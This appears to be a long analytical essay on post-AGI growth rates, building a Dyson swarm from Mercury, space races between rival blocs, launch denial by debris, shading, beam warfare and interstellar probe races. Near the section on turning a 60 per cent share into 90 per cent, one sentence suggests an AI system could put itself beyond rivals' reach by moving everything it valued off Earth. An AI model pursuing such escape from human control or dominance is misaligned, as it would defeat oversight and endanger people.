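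Construction time matters more as growth speeds up. In an economy that grows at 0.8 a year, equipment tied up in a building site for two years produces nothing while the economy doubles more than twice. But builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay is only about half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks that robot crews working day and night could finish large plants in three to six months. The average delay would then be two to three months.

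People also want to consume some of what the economy makes. With moderate saving, Binder puts the doubling time at around two years. One reader asked who would buy the output of an economy that doubled so often, and another replied that governments might spend it on an arms race, which has no natural limit. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about the series, Binder argues that competition makes it hard for anyone to settle for slow growth. Rival blocs would therefore save more than a peaceful society, and their economies would double in closer to one year than two.

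The present American economy has the wrong mix of industries for any of this to happen as soon as full automation arrives. Binder estimates that changing the mix would take several years.

### How reliable the one-year figure is

Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) again puts the doubling time at roughly a year. He says this is in line with earlier estimates that assume full automation, including Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's for Forethought. The agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because full automation is the assumption that matters most and all these estimates share it. Binder himself writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen.

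Binder's method has the advantage of using data on real factories, but averages over whole industries can hide one machine that is very hard to make. Several readers of the first essay thought advanced chips were such a case, because chip factories are extremely complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, so owners can spend heavily to make up for the delay, but he accepted that a larger sector in his data might conceal the problem. Another reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of these metals as prices rose, but electronics need some gold.

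Robot makers already face a bottleneck of this kind. *How fast could robot production scale up*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that robot production doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast rotation into slow, accurate joint movements, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, which is about 30 times present output, or five doublings. Epoch expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond, but they need new factories first, so production could not jump much above the current trend at first.

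In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder allows factories to use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and to pick the cheapest production method from any period since 1947. This shortens his central estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months. The energy sector might double even faster. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Binder has designed a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labour could double within weeks. However, every other sector would have to keep up for the whole economy to grow that fast.

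Some writers look to biology for a much shorter minimum doubling time. One proposal in the forum discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (2025) is to breed huge amounts of biological material as fast as fruit flies, which can double their mass in one to three days, and then turn it into large biological robots. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence. Fruit flies show that a physical system can copy itself in days, but they eat food made by other organisms and don't have to smelt iron or make chips.

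For roughly equal rivals, the range of possible doubling times matters more than the exact figure. A six-month delay leaves the late starter 16 per cent smaller than the leader if industry doubles every two years, but it leaves the leader almost three times as large if industry doubles every four months. Binder also finds similar maximum rates for other rich countries, which suggests that blocs with equally good automation would grow at similar speeds if each had access to a full supply chain.

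### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury

In a preprint, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. Their plan relies on full automation and an energy feedback loop, in which collectors supply the power to lift more material off the planet, and that material is made into more collectors.

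They assume the following:

1. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
2. A third of the sunlight that falls on a collector arrives at Mercury as usable energy.
3. A tenth of that energy throws material into space, at a cost of about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and refining, or is lost.
4. Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
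5. It takes five years to turn freshly mined material into working collectors in the right orbit.

On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days. The last collectors start working five years later, about 36 years after the project begins.

The swarm's doubling time is much shorter than the five-year build time, because each collector supplies energy for many others while the first of them are still under construction. Sunlight at Mercury's average distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. A third of this is usable, and a tenth of that third goes into lifting, which leaves 300 watts for the task. One square metre of collector has a mass of 3.92 kilograms in the plan, and since half of the mined material is waste, the machines must lift 7.84 kilograms to make it. That takes about 71 megajoules, which an existing square metre of collector provides in less than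 three days. In a year it lifts enough material for about 134 more square metres.

To cover a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the swarm has to grow from 1 square kilometre to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which takes about 55 doublings, or one every eight months on average over 36 years. With the same inputs and a build time of one year, the doubling time would fall to about ten weeks and the mining would take about ten years. The build time is therefore the assumption that matters most. Armstrong and Sandberg give little justification for it beyond noting that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit.

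Growth of this kind adds little for many years. No new collectors arrive in the first five years. By year 10 the swarm covers about 670 square kilometres, one part in 60 trillion of its final size. With the same method throughout and an eight-month doubling time, the last four years of mining contain six doublings, so the planet would still have more than 98 per cent of its mass at the start of that period.

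The result holds up reasonably well when the inputs change. Recalculating from the five assumptions, with the lifting energy fixed at nine megajoules, gives about 36 years of mining instead of 31. Lifting twice as much useful material per unit of energy would remove most of the difference. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise argue in general terms that the swarm needs only a few rounds of mining and building, as long as the feedback works.

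The plan leaves out limits on equipment, which could matter more. In the plan, only energy limits growth, and mining robots, refineries and the electromagnetic launchers that throw material off the planet are available whenever they are needed. In the last eight months of mining, these launchers would have to lift about 8 trillion tonnes a second. A launcher also needs time to lift enough material for its own replacement. If that took a year, the swarm could not double every eight months, however much sunlight it collected.

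A swarm could use much less than all of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 3.92 kilograms per square metre corresponds to iron half a millimetre thick, but they expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by struts. The films alone would weigh about 8 grams per square metre, so a complete set of them would take roughly a thousandth of Mercury's mass. In that case, rivals would run out of sunlight to capture long before they ran out of material.

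*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* describes a smaller project that uses Mars. It allows four years to set up the first factories and estimates that the swarm could supply all of Earth's power about fifty years after the first spacecraft left. Its growth curve also stays close to zero for most of that time and then rises steeply. The builders can divide the swarm's power between Earth and further expansion. Each additional percentage point sent to Earth delays completion by only a few months, but that delay would matter more in a race than in peacetime.

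### Forty-eight doublings

Suppose an industry in space begins with 10⁹ kilograms (a million tonnes) of machines and grows until it has converted a mass equal to Mercury's, 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. It must grow by a factor of 3.3 × 10¹⁴, which takes about 48 doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time for 48 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Present growth of robot production | 144 years |
| 2 years | Full automation, today's methods, moderate saving | 96 years |
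| 1 year | Full automation, today's methods, all output reinvested | 48 years |
| 8 months | Slow end of the estimate with better methods; average in the Mercury plan | 32 years |
| 4 months | Fast end of the estimate with better methods | 16 years |
| 1 month | Hypothetical | 4 years |

The size of the first shipment hardly affects these totals. Starting with a thousand tonnes instead of a million adds ten doublings, which take 10 years at one year each and 10 months at one month each. But all the rows use a constant doubling time, and no industry has ever kept one for anything like 48 doublings. The estimates for Earth also come from factories with air, water and supply chains built up over a century, none of which exist on Mercury.

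### Two builders, one of them late

Suppose actors A and B follow the Mercury plan equally well, but B starts later. If both swarms double every eight months, the ratio of their sizes depends only on the delay.

| B's delay | A's swarm relative to B's while both grow | A's share if both mine Mercury until it runs out | First array B needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 63% | 1.7 km² |
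| 1 year | 2.8 times | 74% | 2.8 km² |
| 2 years | 8 times | 89% | 8 km² |
| 4 years | 64 times | 98% | 64 km² |

A delay of about 19 months gives the leader a fivefold lead. The last column shows what B would have to send to catch up, assuming that it could also scale up its mining equipment to match. After four years it would need 64 square kilometres of panels instead of one, which would be expensive, but a large state could probably afford it if it could build the first kilometre at all. After 20 years it would need a billion square kilometres, about twice the surface area of the Earth. B could therefore catch up only near the beginning, and it would have to notice the leader's swarm while it was still too small to alarm anyone.

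The gap between A and B would be enormous in absolute terms well before A completed its swarm. A swarm that catches 0.1 per cent of the Sun's light gathers 3.8 × 10²³ watts, about 20 billion times humanity's present energy supply, before conversion losses. It reaches this size ten doublings before completion, or almost seven years at eight months per doubling. If B were two years behind A at that point, it would have 2.5 billion times humanity's present supply, but only an eighth of A's.

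This lead may not last, because A's swarm stops growing when it runs out of material or sunlight, while B's continues. If they use thin mirrors or mine different planets and asteroids, and A leaves half of the sunlight free, B's swarm will be as large as A's two years after A's stops growing. A's lead becomes permanent only if resources run out before B catches up, or if A takes B's half of the sunlight or uses those two years to stop B from growing, for example by placing collectors nearer the Sun to shade B's.

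### Heat, materials and the energy to lift them

On Earth, waste heat becomes a problem after relatively few doublings of the energy supply. Humanity's present energy supply, spread over the planet's surface, amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre. A hundredfold increase, which takes fewer than seven doublings, would bring it to 3.7 watts per square metre, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Solar farms would add less heat than this because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway, but all the heat from fusion or fission would be additional.

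Heat could also slow the dismantling of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that the machines might have trouble cooling the planet's core, but they don't calculate how much heat the work would release. The machines would lift half of the planet in the last eight months of mining, which would take an average of about 2.7 × 10²² watts, even allowing for weaker gravity as the planet shrinks. If the work also released heat into the ground at a tenth of that rate, a surface the size of Mercury's would have to reach about 5,000 kelvin to radiate it away, well above iron's boiling point of around 3,100 kelvin.

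The material that the machines launch might carry this heat away. The heat would warm the rock and metal by only a few hundred degrees, and they could then cool in space. But in the plan, refining and losses take nine times as much energy as lifting, so most of the refining would have to happen away from the planet. The preprint does suggest putting a processing factory in orbit. If the machines could not remove their heat this way, they would have to mine over a much longer period, and an early starter would have more rivals by the time it finished.

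A finished swarm must also eventually radiate all the energy it captures as heat. If it does so from a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the outside of that sphere must be at about 360 degrees Celsius. Ordinary computer chips fail well below that temperature. A swarm at Earth's distance could radiate the same power at about 120 degrees but would need roughly seven times the area. Rivals might therefore compete for room to cool their computers as well as for sunlight, and the best positions would depend on what each wants the energy for.

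The energy needed to lift mass is a smaller obstacle than it may appear. Giving a kilogram escape velocity from Earth takes about 63 megajoules, seven times as much as from Mercury, but even a sevenfold increase would lengthen the energy payback time of a collector near Mercury only from three days to three weeks. Mars would be a much slower base because it has stronger gravity than Mercury and receives about a fifteenth as much sunlight per square metre. The same collector there would take around two months to pay back its energy.

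Rare materials are harder to assess. Mercury is mostly iron and silicates, which suit mirrors and simple heat engines, but Armstrong and Sandberg do not work out where the machines would get the materials for their electronics. In his interview with Forethought, Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, partly because manufacturers can replace them or use less. This is plausible for copper wiring, where aluminium already works, but less certain for a chip plant on another planet, which would need small amounts of many very pure substances. Nobody has published a full list of what such a plant would have to make for itself.

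Even if engineers overcame all of this, the Sun's total energy output would eventually limit growth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines the "Dyson limit" as the moment when energy demand equals that output. At Binder's faster rates, demand would double 44 times and reach this limit in 15 to 29 years.

Epoch AI points out that very few people have tried to estimate how hard such technologies are to develop, as opposed to how capable AI might become. It praises Armstrong and Sandberg's approach, exploratory engineering, in which researchers work out what known physics allows. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used this approach in 1903 to show that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch admits that it picked its examples to make the point and that the failures might look much worse. Tsiolkovsky was also right that rockets could work, but no one could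 have used his equation to predict when they would or which country would build them first, which is what matters in a race.

### Whether growth on Earth would decide the contest first

A swarm may come too late to affect the balance of power. If industry on Earth doubles every year, its energy use can rise a hundredfold within seven years of the shift to heavy industry. Ten years into the Mercury plan, the swarm would deliver only about a tenth of humanity's present energy supply. It would take about 16 years to overtake an Earth whose energy use had grown a hundredfold. Someone who dominated the Earth by then could decide who was allowed to build in space.

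How likely this is depends on how growth on Earth works. If Davidson's equation holds, hundredfold growth turns a 60 to 40 split into 51 to 1, and the contest would be decided before the swarm mattered. If growth rates are equal or copying is quick, the split stays at 60 to 40. A late starter on Earth would catch up once the leader reached the heat limit, unless the leader had taken the remaining sites or moved its industry into space.

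Growth on Earth might also distract the stronger side from space. The first array in the Mercury plan is small, so a weaker bloc that cared little about consumption or growth on Earth might start building before a stronger bloc that was focused on them. The weaker bloc's swarm would eventually produce more energy than all of Earth's industry.

But a bloc that can build self-replicating industry in space can almost certainly build it on Earth as well, and so can any rival with similar technology. All of them would know how far a year's delay would set them back, and it is hard to see why any of them would wait that long. A bloc with more industry on Earth can also send more equipment to space. If it had 51 times its rival's industry and sent 51 times as much equipment, the advantage would be equivalent to a head start of almost four years, assuming industry in space doubled every eight months.

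If growth on Earth left the split at 60 to 40, the larger bloc could send 1.5 times as much equipment as the smaller one. At the same doubling time, equipment grows by that factor in less than five months, so the smaller bloc could cancel out the difference by launching five months earlier, and would pull ahead if it launched a year earlier. Equal growth on Earth would thus preserve the balance only until the first launch, after which a few months' difference in timing would matter more than the difference in size.

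## Physical calculations: whether a first mover could keep rivals out

An actor that reaches space a few months early still has to stay ahead until the resources run out. This would be much easier if it could stop its rivals from leaving Earth, occupy the positions they need, or destroy what they build.

### Launch denial by debris

Launch denial means leaving Earth and then preventing rivals from following. The best-known proposal is to fill the space around Earth with debris. Objects in low orbit travel at about eight kilometres a second, so even a tiny fragment can wreck a spacecraft. Each collision makes new fragments, which can cause more collisions. Engineers call a runaway chain of collisions Kessler syndrome, and researchers at Stanford University warn that it could "potentially close off access to space".

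Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, tests this idea with a simple formula for the expected number of fatal collisions during one launch:

E = n × σ × v × T

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is their speed relative to the rocket, and T is the time the rocket spends among them. The chance of getting through is e^(−E).

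Forethought assumes that a rocket has a cross-section of 100 square metres and spends 500 seconds in the crowded zone. It estimates the density of debris from the risk to satellites that cannot dodge, which each have between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal collision per year. For a rocket, this gives an E of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one fatal collision in two million launches. The risk is low because a rocket crosses the zone in minutes, while satellites stay there for years.

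Accidental debris could make this much worse. Forethought combines several pessimistic assumptions to consider a case in which space is 500,000 times as dangerous as it is today. E is then 0.25, and about 78 per cent of launches would still succeed. Each successful launch would cost at least 28 per cent more because of the rockets lost.

If the debris were ten times as dangerous again, only 8 per cent of unprotected rockets would get through, but a shield that stopped nine out of ten fragments would bring the figure back to 78 per cent. The International Space Station has shields of this kind, in which a thin outer sheet shatters a fragment into a cloud and a thicker wall behind absorbs it. Rockets don't have them because today's risk is too low to justify the weight.

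Forethought concludes that shielding probably makes a lasting closure impossible, even if someone releases debris on purpose. In an extreme case with an E of 100, it thinks engineers could reduce the danger a hundredfold. That may not be enough, since an E of 1 still means losing almost two thirds of rockets. Routine launches would need closer to a thousandfold reduction.

Forethought's main worry is still deliberate debris, especially if the actor releasing it already has a self-sustaining base beyond Earth. Other countries would probably notice the preparations, and could attack the launch sites or send up their own spacecraft before the debris blocked their way. The actor would also have to keep replacing the debris as it fell back to Earth. An actor able to hold off the rest of the world for that long could probably have dominated Earth without the debris, and no actor is that strong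 under rough parity.

Even a temporary closure could matter. If the leader's industry in space doubled every eight months, it would grow eightfold during a two-year closure. But that industry would have to be self-sufficient before the closure began, because the leader would also be cutting itself off from factories on Earth.

Space debris could upset the balance of power on Earth even if it didn't prevent any launches. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* says that deliberately created debris could make the most useful orbits "totally inhospitable". Governments use satellites in these orbits to check that others are keeping arms control agreements and to detect missile launches. Without these satellites, a surprise attack might look more attractive.

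Forethought thinks other ways of blocking launches, such as sabotaging launch sites or shooting down rockets as they climb, could be far more effective than debris, but it did not study them. They would also be open acts of war, so a leader could use them only if it could withstand the retaliation.

### Getting between rivals and the Sun

Once several actors have collectors in space, one of them could try to take the others' sunlight by placing its own closer to the Sun. If its swarm blocks 1 per cent of the Sun's light, everyone farther out loses 1 per cent of their supply on average. But collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster, so their shadows keep moving, and the actor could not easily keep one particular rival shaded.

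Shading therefore does little harm until a swarm is nearly complete, but then it quickly becomes serious. A swarm that doubles every eight months goes from blocking an eighth of the light to blocking all of it in two years.

A rival in A's shade could respond by building closer to the Sun, where it would need much less area to catch the same light. A complete sphere at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun has about a fifteenth of the area of one at Mercury's distance. The rival would then shade A, giving A a reason to move inward too, and the race would continue until the collectors could not withstand the heat.

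| Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Area of a complete sphere (Earth's distance = 1) | Temperature of its outer surface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 120°C |
| 0.39 (Mercury) | 0.15 | 360°C |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 610°C |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 970°C |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1,490°C |

The temperatures are for a complete swarm that radiates all its energy outward as heat. Aluminium melts at 660°C and iron at about 1,540°C. An actor that only wanted to block light could build closer to the star than one that wanted to use the light, because a good mirror absorbs little heat and needs few electronics.

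Arriving first at Mercury's distance therefore gives no lasting protection. The advantage goes to whoever can build the most heat-resistant collectors, and that could be a latecomer who learned from the leader's designs. Only a swarm at the closest workable distance is safe from shading, so the first to fill that space would have a real advantage. The areas and temperatures follow from basic physics, but how quickly either side could rebuild its swarm closer to the Sun is a guess.

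### Scarce sites

Some places are much better than others for starting an industry. The Moon's axis is almost upright, so near its poles the Sun stays close to the horizon all year. A few high ridges there are in sunlight most of the time, while most of the Moon has nights that last two weeks. Some nearby craters never receive sunlight and contain ice. An actor that occupied the best ridges could run its machines almost continuously, whether or not it had a legal right to be there.

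Orbits around Earth differ in a similar way. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* explains that solar panels in the right orbits get stronger and more constant sunlight than panels on the ground. These orbits are already filling up. The Stanford researchers count around 10,000 working satellites in 2024, about ten times the number a decade earlier.

The value of such a site in a race depends on how long its loss delays a rival. If industry doubled every eight months, a three-month delay from having to use a worse part of the Moon would leave B's industry 23 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. If industry doubled every month, the same delay would leave it at an eighth of the size. But B may not need the Moon, since the Mercury plan starts on Mercury.

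A also could not keep B out of the solar system by occupying Mercury. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, roughly seven times the mass needed for a complete set of very thin mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Not all of that material is suitable, and sunlight in the middle of the belt is only about a seventh as strong as at Earth, so B would start more slowly. To keep B out altogether, A would have to occupy or guard thousands of widely scattered bodies.

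### Attack and defence

A leader with far more energy might be able to destroy its rivals' industry. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the Mercury plan, discussed this in *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that distance protects a defender, since a missile fired at Mars would take months to arrive and its target could move in the meantime. Objects in Earth orbit are close together, so lasers, missiles and debris are much more dangerous there. Sandberg also suspected that once travel became easy, several hostile parties would find it hard to share one solar system. He was reasoning aloud and gave no figures.

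Military writers disagree about whether attackers have the advantage even in Earth orbit, where they have real equipment to study. The strategist Colin Gray, quoted in an article in The Space Review, wrote that attack may seem stronger in space because there is no terrain to hide behind and there are few valuable targets. Brad Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls the belief that attackers have the advantage a misperception that pushes states into a needless arms race. The Space Review article recommends, among other measures, replacing a few expensive satellites with many cheap ones. A Dyson swarm would take this much further. A swarm that caught 0.1 per cent of the Sun's light at Mercury's distance would need about 42 trillion collectors of one square kilometre each.

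The strongest claims that defence has the advantage concern far greater distances. Beren Millidge, in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), concludes that an attacker would need far more resources than a defender in a war between two mature, well-prepared galaxies. He makes an exception for a young civilisation, which a first strike might destroy with few resources, and this exception would cover any swarm in its early years. 80,000 Hours, which publishes research and interviews on global problems, also describes a difficulty for attackers. They could widen a laser beam to hit scattered targets, but the beam would soon become too weak to do much damage.

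Within the solar system, a leader could have enough power for even a widened beam to work. Suppose A catches 0.1 per cent of the Sun's light and can turn a tenth of that into beams, which is only a guess. If it spread this power over a circle 500,000 kilometres wide, more than the distance from Earth to the Moon, the light would still be about 140 times as strong as sunlight at Earth. A thin dark sheet inside the circle would reach about 870°C. No collector could dodge a beam that wide, and it would have no warning because the beam would arrive as soon as it could be seen. By contrast, a missile travelling at 100 kilometres a second would take 17 days to get from the Earth to the Sun.

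Dispersal would still give B some time. A would need more than 200,000 such circles to cover a whole sphere at Mercury's distance. If it spent ten seconds on each, the attack would take about 25 days. B could also protect its collectors by mixing them with A's, so that a wide beam would burn both. If a collector's front reflected 99 per cent of the beam and its dark back radiated heat, it would stay below 200°C unless the beam hit it from behind.

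B could also fire back. If it were two years behind and had an eighth of A's energy, it would need about 200 days to do the damage A could do in 25, but it could start with the parts of A's industry that were hardest to replace. A large energy advantage would therefore not make A safe unless A could destroy B's beams at the start. Similarly, a much smaller nuclear arsenal can deter a larger one if enough of it survives a first strike. If neither side's beams could survive a first strike, both would have a strong reason to shoot first.

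These figures show only that the energy would be sufficient. Nobody knows whether an actor could build and aim beams on this scale, or how well B could hide its own. The estimate weakens the argument that distance alone would protect rivals around the same star, at least once one of them has a substantial swarm. Before then, B's industry in space would be safer from beams, but it would be small enough for A to destroy with ordinary missiles.

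### How 60 per cent could become 90 per cent

Forethought left open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Suppose A and B send equipment into space in proportion to their strength, 60 to 40, and both industries then grow at the same rate. A begins with 1.5 times as much as B and needs nine times as much when the resources run out, so the ratio between them has to grow sixfold. A head start of about 2.6 doubling times would achieve this without A keeping B out.

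| Doubling time in space | Head start that takes A from 60% to 90% | Head start that takes A from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 year | 2.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 8 months | 21 months | 25 months |
| 4 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 1 month | 11 weeks | 14 weeks |

A slightly faster industry would have the same effect. If A doubled every 8 months and B every 8.4 months, A would reach 90 per cent over 50 doublings. But this would take 33 years, and B could stop falling further behind by copying A's methods just once in that time.

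However A gets ahead, it can keep its lead only if B fails to respond while it still can. For the first decade of the Mercury plan, A's swarm would be too small to matter much. B would still have 40 per cent of the power on Earth, and under rough parity it could threaten A with losses that A would not accept. So A would have to hide its swarm, persuade B that the swarm was harmless, or put itself beyond B's reach. An AI system might manage the last more easily than a state, because it could move everything it valued off Earth, while a state's people would remain.

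A would also have to keep its 90 per cent. If it left sunlight or material unclaimed, B would go on growing after A had stopped. If it claimed everything but built too far out, B could move closer to the Sun. To prevent this, A would need the closest workable positions or enough military advantage to keep B away from them.

If industry in space took a year or more to double, A would need a lead of at least two and a half years, and B would have many chances to catch up or intervene. If it doubled every month, a lead of 11 weeks would be enough, and B might not have its first shipment ready by then.

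## Models of expansion beyond the solar system

Within the solar system, an actor whose industry doubles every few months can get as far ahead as its rivals allow. In a race to other stars, the speed of light limits its lead, and a head start counts for less the farther away the target is. Suppose A sends a probe at 99 per cent of the speed of light to a star 1,000 light years away. The probe arrives after 1,010 years, only ten years later than light sent at the same moment. B can still get there first if it launches a faster probe early enough within those ten years. The margin is about two weeks for a star four light years away and ten million years for a galaxy a billion light years away.

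Launches are also very hard to undo. A radio message sent a year after A's launch would take 99 years to catch up with the probe, and the probe could not return because it carries only enough fuel to stop. A could order it to leave the star alone, but B could not check whether it did.

The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so more of them are passing permanently out of reach. Sandberg (2018) estimates in *Space races* that anything leaving now could travel at most about 15 billion light years. Each year of delay shortens this by roughly one light year, which removes about one part in five billion of the reachable volume, or about one bright galaxy. Rivals who spent a century negotiating would lose about a hundred galaxies out of several billion, so this loss is a poor reason to hurry. But the expansion of space can also make a lead permanent, because an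 actor that settles far enough away before its rival sets off may be somewhere the rival can never reach.

### The price of a faster probe

The energy needed to bring a mass m to speed v is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Near the speed of light, γ rises without limit while the speed hardly changes.

| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Time humanity's present energy supply would need to deliver it | Arrival at 1,000 light years | Launch mass per kilogram that stops at the target |
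|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J | 12 minutes | 2,000 years | 1.7 kg |
| 0.9c | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ J | 1.7 hours | 1,111 years | 4.4 kg |
| 0.99c | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 8 hours | 1,010 years | 14 kg |
| 0.999c | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ J | 28 hours | 1,001 years | 45 kg |

The last column assumes a perfect rocket that turns all its fuel into light. Real engines would need far more.

On a trip of 1,000 light-years, going from 0.9c to 0.99c saves 101 years. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c saves only nine more, but takes 3.5 times as much energy for each kilogram launched and 11 times as much for each kilogram that stops at the destination. Going to 0.9999c saves another 11 months and takes roughly ten times as much energy again for each kilogram that stops.

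A later probe overtakes an earlier one if L/v₁ > d + L/v₂, where L is the distance, v₁ and v₂ are their speeds, with v₁ for the earlier probe, and d is the delay between launches. Over 1,000 light years, a probe at 0.999c can leave up to nine years after one at 0.99c and still arrive first. Sandberg points out that over a billion light years, a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for. Actors who are still improving their rockets should usually wait, unless they are the weaker side and can leave early without anyone noticing.

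### Hanson's model of the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson asked what a long race of this kind would do to the racers. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonists who send "seeds" to "oases", such as stars. A seed lands, builds up an industry and launches more seeds. Hanson makes these assumptions:

1. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights at a frontier that moves at a large fraction of the speed of light.
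2. Colonists vary in what they want, and each colony can act on its own preferences.
3. Technology has stopped improving.
4. The wave has already passed through many generations of colonies.

In a simplified model, a colony with resources R can launch R/C seeds if each seed requires C resources. If one in M seeds survives, each colony founds on average G = R/(C × M) new colonies. Waiting longer raises R, while flying farther or faster raises C or M.

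Hanson's main result is that G must equal 1 at the leading edge. Suppose one colony waits 100 years and launches 1,000 seeds, of which 10 survive. Another launches only 100 seeds after 60 years, and one survives. The slower colony has ten times as many descendants, but the faster line gains 40 years at every stop. After enough stops, only the faster line is at the front, where it reaches the empty stars first but has no resources to spare for anything except the next launch.

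This outcome can occur even if nobody wants it, because colonists who would rather build, study or enjoy themselves fall behind, and the descendants of faster colonists fill the frontier. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonists would ignore projects that pay off slowly, such as capturing most of a star's light. The model does not estimate what share of all resources they would burn. Despite the paper's title, the model is consistent with their using up nearly everything or only a millionth.

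In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later chapter for general readers, Hanson explains why a central government could not hold back the wave of colonists for ever. While the home system is still growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced fleets after anyone who disobeys. Once growth there slows, fast-moving colonists are soon beyond the reach of its threats and rewards, so any rule about expansion would have to take hold before then. Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

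In the cases he could solve mathematically, he also found that colonists selected for speed do not leave in earnest until growth at home begins to slow, because before then they gain more by building up there. If that also holds for the first launches, the contest over the solar system would come before the contest over the stars, and the winner of the first would enter the second with most of the resources.

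### What it costs to reach other galaxies

Hanson's selection effect needs many generations of colonies, but Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three would be enough to reach every star within range. In their plan, machines around the Sun send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and each arrival then sends probes to the stars around it. A probe coasts for most of its journey, so apart from the risk of collisions, a distant galaxy takes hardly more energy to reach than a near one. A wave that moved in steps of ten light years would go through 100 million generations in crossing a billion light years, whereas a direct flight takes one generation, so selection would have almost no opportunity to act.

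"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that the payload is a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid. It bases this mass on living things such as an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a tree. The probe also needs an engine and fuel to stop. Two probes go to each galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 0.99c, because at that speed a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe.

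| Engine for stopping | Speed | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Launch energy, 30-gram payload | Launch energy, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes of sunlight | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch energies are based on a complete Dyson swarm that turns a third of the Sun's light into usable power, and launchers that waste half of that power. Under the plan, building the swarm takes decades, longer than the launches.

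The payload's mass matters more than anything else in the table. Only the 500-tonne figure rests on a worked-out machine, Freitas's 1980 design. In a race, 11,400 years is a very long time, even though it is short compared with the billions of years the Sun will keep shining, because a rival with 30-gram machines would finish launching on the first day. The engine matters almost as much. A fusion rocket would need a mass of more than a billion tonnes to stop a 30-gram payload travelling at 0.99c, so an actor that mastered antimatter could reach over five times as many galaxies as one that had not.

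Probes that refuel on the way can partly make up for slow engines. Sandberg reports that at 0.5c, stopping every billion years to regain speed extends a probe's range by 86 per cent. The gain is smaller for faster probes.

### Two groups racing from the same place

Sandberg also considers two groups that set out from the same system at the same time. He assumes that they can turn matter into energy without loss, and that nobody can profitably seize what another group has claimed, since the owner could destroy it first.

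If a group makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and burns the rest to launch them all at one speed, each probe has a Lorentz factor of γ = 1/f. A group that wants to reach everything within a given distance should send its probes to nearby targets more slowly, so that all of them arrive together. It can then put at most about 27 per cent of its matter into probes if the outermost ones are to travel at close to the speed of light, which gives an average γ of 3.7. A probe with that γ would travel at 96 per cent of the speed of light.

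Sandberg finds that when two groups can see each other's plans, the richer one gets everything. Suppose A has 60 units of matter and B has 40, and each turns 10 units into identical probes aimed at the same stars. A has 50 units left for energy and B has 30, so A's probes travel at 0.986c and B's at 0.968c. A's probes reach every star first, with a lead of 19 years at 1,000 light years, so A gets all the stars despite starting with only 60% of the matter.

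With a 51 to 49 split, A still arrives first everywhere, but by only 1.7 years. If B left two years earlier, B would take everything. When the two sides are nearly equal, the outcome could depend on a small difference in launch dates, and each side would have reason to fear that the other had already left.

B can also do better by hiding its choice of targets. If it sends only half as many probes, its 35 remaining units of energy accelerate them to 0.992c, and they reach a distance of 1,000 light years six years before A's. B would then win half the stars with 40 per cent of the resources. A could stop this by concentrating its effort on the same stars, but only if it knew which they were.

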